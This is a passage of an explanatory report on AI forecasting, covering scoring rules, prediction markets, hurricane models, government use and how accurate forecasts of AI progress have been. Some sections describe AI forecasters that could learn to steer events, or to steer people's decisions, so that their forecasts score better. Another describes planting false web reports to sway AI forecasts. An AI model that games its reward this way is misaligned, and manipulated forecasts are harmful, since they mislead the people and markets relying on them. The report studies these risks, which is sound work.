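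The distortion depends on how much the forecast influences the outcome. Suppose raising the forecast by one percentage point never changes the event's probability by more than 0.2 points. According to Oesterheld and colleagues' formulas, the best-scoring forecast can then be at most 10 points from the true probability under the Brier score, and at most about 4.5 points under the logarithmic score.

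For yes-or-no questions with a known limit on the forecast's influence, scoring rules can bring the forecast with the highest expected score as close to the truth as desired. But the reward for accuracy has to vary enormously across the probability scale. An expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and only a few cents near one-half. For questions with three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee this closeness.

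Requiring forecasts to be honest doesn't determine which fixed point a forecaster should choose. In the paper's bank example, the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. Among honest forecasts, either the lowest or the highest always scores best, so no strictly proper scoring rule favours 60%. Under the Brier score, 10% and 90% both have an expected score of 0.09, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer a bank that will probably survive to one that will probably fail.

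Developers mostly train AI forecasters on past events, which a forecast can't influence, so this training doesn't reward steering events. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes how an incentive to steer them could still arise. An AI might compare several possible forecasts and choose the one it expects to score best once people have read it. Developers might also run many systems live and keep those with the best records, which would favour any whose forecasts happened to make events more predictable. These are possibilities, and Hudson's own experiments use a toy environment.

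### Scoring only forecasts that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes rewarding an AI only for forecasts that nobody reads. A random process occasionally hides a forecast from everyone, and an automatic system scores it when the outcome is known. People can read the other forecasts. The AI therefore does best by estimating what would happen if nobody read its answer. For the bank, that estimate might be a 5% chance of a run. Publishing it would raise the chance to 5.2%, so the forecast would be nearly right.

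The error can be larger when people respond more strongly. In an experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke had an AI forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If a forecast was published, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The AI learned to forecast profits almost perfectly when its forecasts were hidden, but its published forecasts stayed wrong.

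People would also have to go without the hidden forecasts, which might include a warning of war, and they couldn't ask another AI the same question instead. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* suggests that the AI could plan using imagined cases in which its forecast is hidden, so that nobody has to hide a real one. Its answers would then depend on how well it models a world where nobody sees them.

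Oesterheld and colleagues discuss training methods that work like the newspaper's updates, correcting each forecast towards the outcome without rewarding its effect on the outcome. These methods produce honest forecasts under suitable conditions. When there are several fixed points, the starting point determines which one the AI reaches, so developers would still need to check that the fixed point it reaches is a good one.

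Another approach is to ask for conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a run with and without an emergency loan. But the AI could then influence which response people choose, like a trader in a decision market. In an example Hudson takes from earlier work, action A has a 50% chance of success and action B has 25%. If the AI reports these chances honestly, people choose A and the AI's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If it reports only a 20% chance for A, people choose B and its expected score improves to −0.56, because B's result is easier to predict.

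Hudson proposes rewarding two AIs only for beating each other's forecasts, so that neither gains by steering people toward a more predictable action. If one AI understates the best action's chance of success, the other can report it honestly. A decision-maker who goes by the more favourable of the two forecasts for each action will then choose the best one, and the honest AI will win. The main proof assumes that both AIs know the true probabilities, which real forecasters don't. Competition also can't correct a mistake that both AIs make.

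### Trading profits

Traders can also change what they forecast, since buying on a forecast raises the price. At a prediction-market conference in 2026, one company founder told Astral Codex Ten that their AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Another said their company was beating the stock market by 25%, with a portfolio meant to be unaffected by whether the market rises or falls. The two companies, Preseen and FutureSearch, stand to gain from a reputation for accuracy. Astral Codex Ten believes the claims but acknowledges that the stock-market result could be luck.

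Preseen's claim implies that it multiplied its money about 57,000 times, but this growth depended on starting with only $35. A stake that small can grow quickly on mispriced contracts in thin markets, where a large stake would move the price. The founder did not expect to repeat this growth, because the AI had already taken most of the easy profits and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. Some outside evidence of the company's skill in finance comes from Market Pulse, a Metaculus tournament on financial questions, where its bot beat every human, although forecasting well there does not guarantee trading profits.

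General-purpose models did badly in a test with real money. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) summarises an experiment called Prediction Arena, in which six leading models traded on their own for 57 days. All six lost money on Kalshi, between 16% and 30.8% of their stake, while losses on Polymarket averaged 1.1%. The companies' systems are built for forecasting and these models were not, so the result doesn't refute the companies' claims.

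The difference between the two platforms suggests that profit is a poor measure of forecasting accuracy. Profit also depends on timing, bet size and the trader's appetite for risk. A trader who keeps buying contracts at 97 cents on events with a true 97% chance has no edge, but has a 54% chance of winning 20 independent bets in a row and looking skilled. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov prefer to score an AI by how much more accurate its forecasts are than the market price, as ForecastBench does on market questions. They calculate that detecting a true advantage of 0.02 in Brier score takes about 350 resolved forecasts.

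A forecasting advantage becomes less profitable as rivals copy it. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs 50 cents. An AI with the correct forecast has an expected profit of 10 cents per contract. Its own purchases might push the price to 55 cents, halving the expected profit on the next one. A rival with the same forecast might then buy until the price reaches 59 cents. The market price becomes more accurate, but neither AI can earn much more from that forecast. Profits also shrink if weaker traders quit, because one trader's gains in a prediction market are another's losses. Astral Codex Ten predicts that bots will end up competing with one another for careless sports bettors' money.

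When many traders use the same method, prices can also start to conform to it. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites research by MacKenzie and Millo on the Black-Scholes-Merton model for pricing options, which "made itself true" by changing how traders behaved. If many AIs relied on the same forecast, market prices could move to match it even if it was wrong. Prediction-market contracts eventually resolve, and traders who share a mistake then lose money. Stocks have no resolution date, so a shared mistake about a company could last much longer.

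### Prices as a shared reference

Once accurate AI forecasts are cheap, few people will need a prediction market just to get a good probability. Astral Codex Ten argues that market prices will still be useful when AIs give different forecasts. If one person's AI predicts that a president will do well and another's predicts the opposite, neither person has much reason to accept the other's forecast. In a market, the AIs have to bet money on their forecasts, and the price combines those forecasts into one number both people can cite. Cheap AI traders could also make markets practical for many more questions, including ones too obscure to attract human experts.

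The price would still depend on who had the most money and what they knew. It could also become partly circular, because AI forecasters already use market prices as evidence. If most traders were AIs that stayed close to the current price, the price could seem to reflect the views of hundreds of forecasters when it reflected the research of only a few. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite an argument that prices coordinate traders' beliefs because everyone can see them, which could explain why prices are usually accurate but sometimes fail.

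Another way to combine forecasts from AIs with different owners is to give more weight to the more confident ones, but owners could then exaggerate their AIs' confidence to gain influence. In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) have each AI stake something on its forecast and use the stakes as weights. Under their payment formula, an AI does best by staking an amount proportional to how much it expects to outperform the others.

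### When many people consult similar systems

People who rely on different forecasters tend to make different mistakes. Suppose 20 lenders each have a 5% chance of badly misjudging the same housing market. If their errors are independent, one lender makes the mistake on average, and there is almost no chance that all 20 do. If they all rely on one AI with the same 5% chance of error, the average is still one, but 5% of the time all 20 make the mistake. A financial system can survive the failure of one lender much more easily than the failure of all 20.

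Using several models helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Li, Li and Cong found a correlation of 0.62 between models' errors. At that correlation, averaging ten equally accurate models with no consistent bias reduces the squared error by about 34%, and averaging any number reduces it by at most 38%. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong at once. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show how much of the shared error comes from similar training or from reading the same news.

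AI forecasters that search the web can also find news planted to influence them. Suppose an AI gives an event a 10% chance, then finds a false report that it considers four times as likely to appear if the event is coming as if it is not. The odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, and the forecast rises to 31%. If another site copies the report and the AI treats the copy as independent evidence, the forecast reaches 64%. Someone who had bought contracts on the event at 10 cents could then sell them for more to traders who follow the AI. If the report says that a bank is about to fail, the higher forecast might lead depositors to withdraw their money and cause the failure.

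Markets provide some protection, because anyone who recognises the report as false can profit by trading against it. But fewer traders will recognise it if most use AIs that read the same pages. Researchers could measure an AI's susceptibility to false reports by adding some to its search results in a backtest and recording how far its forecasts move.

People can also try to manipulate how a question resolves. In *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, Véliz describes people who threatened a journalist to get a report on a missile strike changed, so that they would win a $900,000 bet on a prediction market. An AI with the best possible forecast of the strike could still lose such a bet if the threats worked.

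Bias could also come from an AI's owner or a government. Astral Codex Ten suggests that states might impose political bias on their countries' AIs, or developers might accidentally introduce it through training data. A good overall record wouldn't rule out such bias. If an owner moved otherwise correct forecasts by five points on 10 sensitive questions out of 1,000, the average Brier score would worsen by 0.000025, far too little for any existing tournament to detect.

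### Prediction as power

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in her book *Prophecy* (2026) that predictions about people are often a way of exercising power over them. She contrasts these with weather forecasts, which don't affect the rain. *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (2026) applies her argument to technology executives. If people believe an executive's product will transform the world, they buy it and help the prediction come true. Véliz compares accepting such predictions uncritically to obeying an order in advance.

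She also argues that increasingly accurate predictions about people can be a sign of control, just as it is easy to predict where someone in jail will be tomorrow. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) makes a related point formally. A company with little influence can improve its predictions only by understanding people better, while one with a lot of influence can also profit by steering their behaviour.

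Véliz sometimes goes too far, claiming that being able to predict what people will do indicates manipulation and tyranny. Superforecasters did well on the 2026 Senate races, but nobody thinks they controlled the voters. Much human behaviour is predictable because people follow habits, laws and their own plans. Refusing to forecast also has drawbacks. In the review *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (The Philosopher, 2026), Martin Cohen objects that conservationists and people trying to stop civilians being bombed have to care about possible futures and about worldly power.

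The best reply to Véliz is that scoring predictions limits the power of the people who make them. An executive or a minister can gain influence from a bold, vague claim that nobody checks. Harford describes Tetlock's research as an attempt to get past experts' plausible justifications by testing what they predicted. Precise questions and public records let outsiders test powerful people's predictions in the same way, and cheap AI forecasts would let far more outsiders try. Véliz tells readers to ask who benefits from a prediction and what evidence supports it, and a long record of scored forecasts is some of the best evidence they could have.

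This reply works well when the forecaster has little influence over the event, but less well when a company chooses which questions its AI answers or when publishing a forecast can bring about the outcome. In the bank example, an owner who had bet against the banks could publish a forecast of 100% each time, and the AI would have a perfect record. Investigators would have to look at the owner's trades to discover what had happened.

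## How people and institutions use AI forecasts

A person usually reviews an AI forecast before it informs a decision, and can follow it, adjust it or ignore it. When AI forecasts were poor, this review was a safeguard. Now that the best AI forecasters are close to the best human forecasters in accuracy, the reviewer can easily make the forecast worse, and institutions have to work out where human judgment still helps.

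### Forecasting with an AI assistant

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment, which dates from the GPT-4 era. In it, 991 people recruited online answered six forecasting questions with an AI assistant available. One group's assistant followed superforecasters' methods, while another's was told to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts. People with either of the stronger assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group, but extreme answers to one question affected this result considerably. Without that question, the superforecasting assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%.

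Surprisingly, even a deliberately bad adviser helped a lot. It may still have supplied useful facts, or the control group's model may have been too weak to help. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), notes that the experiment can't distinguish between such explanations. Some later accounts also overstate what it tested. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) describes the result as a 23% gain in "human superforecasting accuracy", but the participants were members of the public.

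An earlier study had found that GPT-4 on its own did not clearly beat answering 50% to everything, so the natural question in 2024 was whether AI could help people forecast. Now the question is whether people can improve on what AI does alone. Ming (2026) studied this in a small pilot, reported in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*. Teams of three in Berkeley, California, discussed live Polymarket questions before each member gave their own forecast. Some teams could consult an AI model, and Ming grouped their members by how they used it.

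| Forecaster | Number of people | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | | 0.035 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four AI models alone, on average | | 0.055 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |

The 42 people with AI had an average error score of about 0.136, only slightly better than the people without it and more than twice the score of the models alone. The nine people who did better than the models alone had scored higher on tests of curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing other people's points of view. Among everyone with AI, scores on reasoning tests did not predict accuracy.

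The pilot is too small to show how common each way of working is. The bottom group did worse than someone answering 50% every time, which requires confident wrong answers, but with only nine people, a few such answers could have produced that result. Strangely, people who adopted the AI's answers had nearly twice its error. Teams answered different sets of questions, and Ming did not standardize when they made their forecasts, so the rows may not be fully comparable.

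### Trusting AI too much or too little

People over-rely on an AI when they accept mistakes they could have caught, and under-rely on it when they override it and lose accuracy. In Ming's pilot, adopting the AI's answer was lazy but still produced better results than working without AI. If AI is the better forecaster, people will usually lose more accuracy by overriding it than by copying it.

Copying also makes a crowd's forecast less useful, because people who all repeat one AI no longer contribute different views. In its review of earlier work, *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) warns that careless use of AI advice can undermine the benefits of human diversity. Schoenegger and colleagues tested for this effect and did not consistently find it, but their participants had less reason to defer to 2024 models than they would to a superhuman forecaster.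 The same review describes a large field experiment in retail, where fully automated demand forecasts did best when uncertainty was high and the horizon was short.

People can find it hard to notice when they rely too little on AI forecasts. Scott Alexander asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a US-China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, and they gave 1% and 2.2%. Alexander's movement has put much of its money and energy into such a treaty, and in Astral Codex Ten he admits that he rejected AI forecasts the first time they seriously challenged his views. His reason was that AI has no record on questions this unusual. That is a fair objection, but anyone can raise it against any forecast they dislike. The objection would be more convincing from someone who had written down beforehand which kinds of question they would trust an AI to forecast.

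### How a weaker forecaster can help

A less accurate forecaster can still improve a more accurate one if they make different mistakes. Let *a* be the average squared error of the better forecaster, *b* that of the weaker one, and *c* the average product of their errors, which is high when they tend to be wrong together. The best weight to give the weaker forecaster is

(a − c) / (a + b − 2c),

and the squared error then falls by

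(a − c)² / (a + b − 2c).

Suppose an AI has an error of 0.10, a team of analysts has an error of 0.12, and *c* is 0.09. Giving the analysts a quarter of the weight minimizes the combined error, which is then 0.0975. If *c* is 0.10, the best weight for the analysts is zero, and giving them any more would increase the error.

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested whether AI forecasts can improve existing forecasts that are more accurate. They took forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models on 4,974 resolved questions and combined them with forecasts from four open-weight models that had no search access. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, but combining the two improved on the existing score by 3.35%, or about 0.0025. The models helped more where markets were thin or crowds were small. When a model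 was given the existing forecast before producing its own, the benefit of combining them roughly halved.

The formula works the same way when the AI forecasts better than people. This suggests asking people for their forecasts before they see the AI's, then combining the two with fixed weights instead of letting people adjust the AI's forecast by intuition. But the weights have to come from past results. Tiwari and colleagues' method does not change the existing forecast until 150 questions have resolved, and few teams of analysts have a scored record that long.

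### AI in hurricane forecasting

Hurricane forecasting is the most complete example of a specialised AI entering official planning. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in its operations in late June 2025. In 2026 it added Google DeepMind's model to some of the model blends its forecasters consult, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

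Conventional weather models use supercomputers to solve the equations that govern the atmosphere. The model described in Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) instead learned patterns from nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 storms. It can make a 15-day forecast in under a minute, so it now generates 1,000 possible scenarios for each storm, up from 50 in 2025. For storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

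The center could judge the new model within a season because it scores everything. Every six hours during a storm, it forecasts the position of the storm's centre and the strength of its winds at eight times, from 12 hours to five days ahead. After the season it compares these forecasts with what happened, and with a simple baseline that knows only the storm's recent movement and the history of past storms. Skill is the percentage by which a forecast improves on the baseline:

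100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the National Hurricane Center's results for 2025. In the Atlantic, the center's two-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by 53.4 nautical miles on average. That was a skill of 72%, but it fell just short of the center's target of 52 nautical miles under a federal law on agency performance. DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks slightly more accurately than the official forecasts up to three days ahead in the Atlantic, and more accurately from two to five days ahead in the eastern Pacific.

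The gap grew in 2026. The meteorologist Michael Lowry reports in WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that up to 6 September, DeepMind's model beat the official track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days. In the Atlantic in 2025, 30% of the official five-day error was about 49 nautical miles. Forecasters can consult a version of DeepMind's forecast while preparing their own, so experts with access to the AI predicted tracks less accurately than the AI alone.

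Some of that loss is deliberate. A model's track can swing back and forth every six or twelve hours, and a county can't repeatedly order and cancel an evacuation. Forecasters therefore move the official track gradually, and Lowry says the center knowingly gives up some accuracy to do so. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's track had the smaller average error but jumped around. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast settled on the right track sooner.

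If a model's forecasts tend to swing and then reverse, averaging its last few runs would be both steadier and more accurate than relying on the latest one. Being slow to follow a swing reduces accuracy only when the swing turns out to reflect new information. The same applies to an AI forecaster that reruns a political question every morning.

People still contribute more to parts of hurricane forecasting other than the track. In 2026, DeepMind's model only matched the official forecasts of storm strength, and the National Hurricane Center's own weighted blend of models did better than either. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October the model correctly predicted Hurricane Isaias would reach the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models at first pointed towards Louisiana, but the center's blended forecast was better on strength. Specialists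 also read live data from aircraft and satellites, which Dan Brown, the center's operations chief, says an algorithm's track forecast doesn't take into account. They then turn the track into the hazard warnings that people on the coast act on.

People who use AI forecasts also have to find out which models to trust. In 2025 the European weather centre's AI model predicted storm tracks well, but it did worse than the simple baseline on storm strength, which Lowry calls it "absolutely atrocious" at forecasting. Meteorologists can't explain why these models are right or wrong in a particular case, so a long record of past forecasts matters even more than for models built on known physics.

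In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett gives a "resounding no" when asked whether AI will replace human forecasters. He also says the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model, but the National Hurricane Center's own 2025 figures contradict this for storm tracks. His "no" is more convincing for the rest of a forecaster's job. For tracks, forecasters could start from the storm position DeepMind's model predicts, record each time they depart from it and why, and check after the season which departures helped.

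### What geopolitics lacks

The center issued 538 official forecasts for the Atlantic and eastern Pacific in 2025, most of which made predictions for several future times. Forecasts for the same storm share errors, so these provide less evidence than 538 independent forecasts would, but they were enough to distinguish a good new forecaster from a bad one. Metaculus's professional forecasters answered 99 questions in the spring 2026 tournament, each on a different subject, so a good record on petrol prices and elections is only weak evidence of skill at forecasting coups.

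The physics of hurricanes hasn't changed in decades, so old storms remain good training data. Political events are fewer, and the factors that drive them change. There is no large record of wars between nuclear powers for a model to learn from, and the few close calls involved different leaders, weapons and alliances.

Evacuating a town before a hurricane changes how many people get hurt but not where the storm lands, so forecasters can warn people as strongly as necessary and still check their forecast afterwards. A forecast of a bank run or an invasion is harder to check because a public warning may help cause or prevent the event.

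The other advantage of hurricane forecasting is institutional. One agency has to issue the forecast, and officials know what it is for. Watches go out about 48 hours before dangerous winds or surge, and warnings about 36 hours before. Foreign ministries could copy that arrangement, though not the physics. The record of judgmental forecasting in government suggests that they have had the most trouble with the institutional side.

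### Forecasting inside governments and firms

The US intelligence community had accurate probability forecasts well before AI could supply them. In 2010 it launched a prediction market on its classified network, where 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts, trading in points instead of money. It later proved more accurate than traditional intelligence reports. Yet one official estimated that finished intelligence reports cited it only 10 to 20 times in total, about twice a year. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed 25 national security professionals to find out why.

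One reason was that nobody took charge of the market. The National Intelligence Council ran it for a while, then handed it back to IARPA, the research agency that had helped to start it. IARPA's leaders decided that running a permanent service was outside their remit, and funding ended in 2020. Agencies also circulated a training module from the tournament that produced superforecasters, but none of the interviewees knew of any attempt to include the tournament's forecasts in a finished report.

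Britain's government has its own forecasting programme, Cosmic Bazaar. It had 2,000 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries when INFER (2023), an American programme, announced a collaboration with it. The two programmes posted identical questions on subjects such as biofuels and AI and compared the answers. INFER has since become the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which supplies some of ForecastBench's questions. Cosmic Bazaar's size shows that officials are willing to forecast, but the American market had twice as many forecasters and still hardly influenced the reports.

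Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* that improving forecasts by a percentage point would be worth tens of billions of dollars, given what the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost. Under the cost-loss rule, that is plausible only if the better forecast would have changed the decision, which a forecast that no report cites can't do.

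Investment firms have fewer of these problems. A trading desk makes its own decisions, learns quickly whether they were right, and loses money if it ignores good advice. Bridgewater built its own AI forecaster and, according to Astral Codex Ten, also keeps trying to hire superforecasters. Good Judgment uses AI for tasks from writing questions to drafting reports but keeps people involved in all its client work. It says language models have not matched superforecasters in that work, though it concedes the sample is small.

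Public examples of a government or central bank relying on a language-model forecaster are hard to find as of early December 2026. Some agencies may be using these forecasters secretly or informally, since any official with a subscription can ask one a question.

### Why accurate forecasts go unused

Samotin and colleagues sorted the interviewees' answers into five kinds of obstacle, and most people mentioned more than one.

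| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics and incentives | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
| Not knowing that the forecasts were accurate | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Methods that users couldn't follow | 8% |

An AI forecaster is much easier to use than a prediction market, and it explains its reasoning, but hardly any interviewees mentioned difficulty of use or a lack of explanation as obstacles. Most of them already had links to forecasting projects, so they may have underestimated how confusing other officials found the market. AI could help more with the third obstacle, because officials can look up its record, and a well-known product is easier to explain to a minister than an anonymous crowd.

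The lack of interest is partly reasonable. Forecasting platforms need questions that will have clear answers, such as whether a country will test a missile by June, but a minister wants to know what the test would mean and what to do about it. Good Judgment partly addresses this by asking decision-makers for topics. AI could help by breaking one vague worry into thirty precise questions, though somebody would still have to say which answers would change the policy.

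Accountability makes officials cautious too. If a minister spends money because of a 20% risk and nothing happens, the minister has to defend the spending, even though the forecast may have been good. Samotin and colleagues report that analysts fear supervisors will judge them on a few forecasts that turned out badly. People who built careers on knowing a region may also resent a crowd that outpredicts them, and would probably resent a machine at least as much.

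Commercial AI forecasters create a secrecy problem that the old prediction market didn't have. They turn each question into dozens of web searches, and a defence ministry's questions reveal what it fears or plans. An agency could run an open-weight model on its own closed network, but the model couldn't search the live web. In Bridgewater's live test, losing web access made forecasts worse than answering 50% every time. The agency would have to keep copying fresh news onto the network, and its model would still be weaker than the best commercial ones.

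### Planning with cheap forecasts

After reading about a charity that hopes to end the common cold, Alexander asked FutureSearch's AI how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The AI read 212 sources and estimated 7%, which took five minutes and cost $8. A rival AI estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%, depending on the question's wording. These forecasts could all be wrong even though they agree. Hiring a team of superforecasters would have taken weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, too much to spend out of curiosity about a charity.

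The low price of AI forecasts matters most to planners with many questions. A food-aid agency that works in 40 countries, for example, might want the chances of five kinds of shock in each, such as a failed harvest or a closed port. Updating those 200 forecasts every week would mean 10,400 a year, or about $83,000 at $8 each. Asking human teams all 200 questions once would cost $4 million at $20,000 a question.

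The agency could also agree in advance what it will do when a forecast passes a certain level. For example, it might move grain into a country whenever the forecast chance of a port closure exceeds 20%, a threshold it can get from the cost-loss rule. Staff then don't have to win an argument about money during a crisis, and each forecast has a set purpose and someone responsible for acting on it, as hurricane warnings do.

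But frequent updates can set off false alarms. Suppose the right forecast is 15% all year, but random differences between runs give the weekly answers a standard deviation of about four points. Each week's answer then has an 11% chance of exceeding 20%, so over a year the agency is almost certain to move grain at least once for no reason. Averaging ten runs each week, as some AI forecasters already do, cuts the chance of a false alarm over the year to about 0.2%. Averaging doesn't help if the AI is consistently wrong, or if all ten runs find the same false report.

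Cheap AI also makes it easier to score old plans. Most strategy documents contain predictions, such as that a programme will reach a million households by 2025 or that a neighbouring country will remain stable. An AI could collect the ones precise enough to check, look up what happened and show which departments are usually too optimistic. But its own predictions for the same period wouldn't be a fair comparison, because it would already have information about the outcomes. Many predictions would also be too vague to score, which might lead people to write the next plan more clearly. The hurricane center publishes a similar review of its own errors every year, including the targets it missed. In most ministries, officials would have to commission such a review of their own plans.

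### The value of doing the forecasting

Harford objects that forecasts are often valuable because of the thinking that goes into them. He compares asking an AI for a forecast to asking one for an essay, where the person who typed the prompt misses the thinking even if the result is good. A scenario-planning exercise gets experts and decision-makers to think through uncertain futures together. He also cites a finding by Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes that people usually become less politically polarised when they compete in forecasting tournaments. Harford guesses that nobody forecasts well with a closed mind.

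That finding supports a narrower claim than Harford's. Tournaments score forecasts, so forecasters who let politics decide their answers will see it in their results. A planning workshop where nobody checks the predictions may not make anyone less sure of themselves. The benefit also goes only to the people who do the forecasting, not to a minister who reads a forecast, whether an AI or a superforecaster produced it.

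The American prediction market gives some indirect support to Harford's view. It looks like a failure when judged by citations, but citations would not show whether using it made 4,300 officials more careful thinkers, and nobody seems to have measured that.

Ming's pilot tested the trade-off directly, though on a tiny scale, by giving another 30 people an AI that asked questions and refused to give answers. Nine of them reasoned back and forth with it, compared with nine of the 42 who had ordinary AI, a difference that could easily be chance. The people who would otherwise have copied an answer scored 0.149, about the same as people with no AI, so making them think for themselves eliminated the gain from using AI. Users also rated the tool only 1 or 2 out of 10. If an institution imposed such a tool, its staff would probably use another one.

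Harford's objection is strongest for the few decisions that leaders must personally understand and defend, such as whether to join a war. It is weak for the food-aid agency's 200 weekly questions, because without AI nobody would have thought about most of them. The agency could have its staff forecast ten of the 200 each quarter before they see the AI's numbers, then discuss the ones where they and the AI disagree most. After a few years, it would have enough scored forecasts to calculate how much weight, if any, to give the staff's numbers.

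## How reliable predictions about AI have been

Any institution that plans more than a year or two ahead now has to guess what AI will be able to do. People have made such guesses since the 1950s, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to compare how accurate different groups have been. Since 2022, AI researchers and superforecasters have mostly underestimated progress, while the best-known public predictions have mostly given dates that were too early.

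### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 researchers with papers at leading machine-learning conferences when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded the answers in 2023. The median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six others. The researchers had correctly predicted 2023 for the essay.

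Grace asked the same questions in summer 2022, mostly of different researchers, and the answers were far less accurate. Nine milestones came before the median predicted date and none came after it. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early. Some had come before the survey. The researchers thought AI would be able to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although the program Pluribus had beaten a World Series champion in 2019. Three months after the survey, ChatGPT reached five more milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

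Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of estimating a date. Someone who calls every fairly hard task six years away would have said 2022 in the first survey and 2028 in the second. If AI then did the task in 2023, the first answer would look much more accurate than the second. The median milestone moved by three years between the surveys, which partly fits this explanation. It would have moved by six years if respondents had always given the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept a fixed view of the future.

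The wording of the question also changed the answers by decades. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, but did not expect them to be able to take over every occupation until 2138. Many of the researchers had probably never thought about the question before, so the accuracy of their 2016 forecasts may owe a lot to luck.

### Superforecasters and people who follow AI

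In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists debated risks to humanity and forecast related events. Superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it about 9%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42 at the 2025 Olympiad, enough for gold.

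People who follow AI closely did better on a survey that the website AI Digest ran around the start of 2025. Its 421 respondents came mostly from social media and a newsletter, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The research organisation Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes.

| Question | Starting level | Median forecast | Outcome |
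|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
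| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right and only Cybench was far off. The respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were, giving 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These three forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to show much.

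Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected them later. We therefore can't use one year of accurate benchmark predictions to judge whose long-range date to trust.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, also run by the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, reviewed these and other forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

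| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, above most of the panel) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
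| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90bn (superforecasters) | $100bn by July 2026 |

AI Digest's respondents forecast 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025. Todd had seven more months of evidence and forecast a lower score for the end of 2026, but was still more optimistic than most of the panel of experts and superforecasters. On this benchmark at least, readers of an AI newsletter forecast more accurately than the panel. Todd also had some successes, such as a forecast of six hours for the task-length question, which seemed on track in October.

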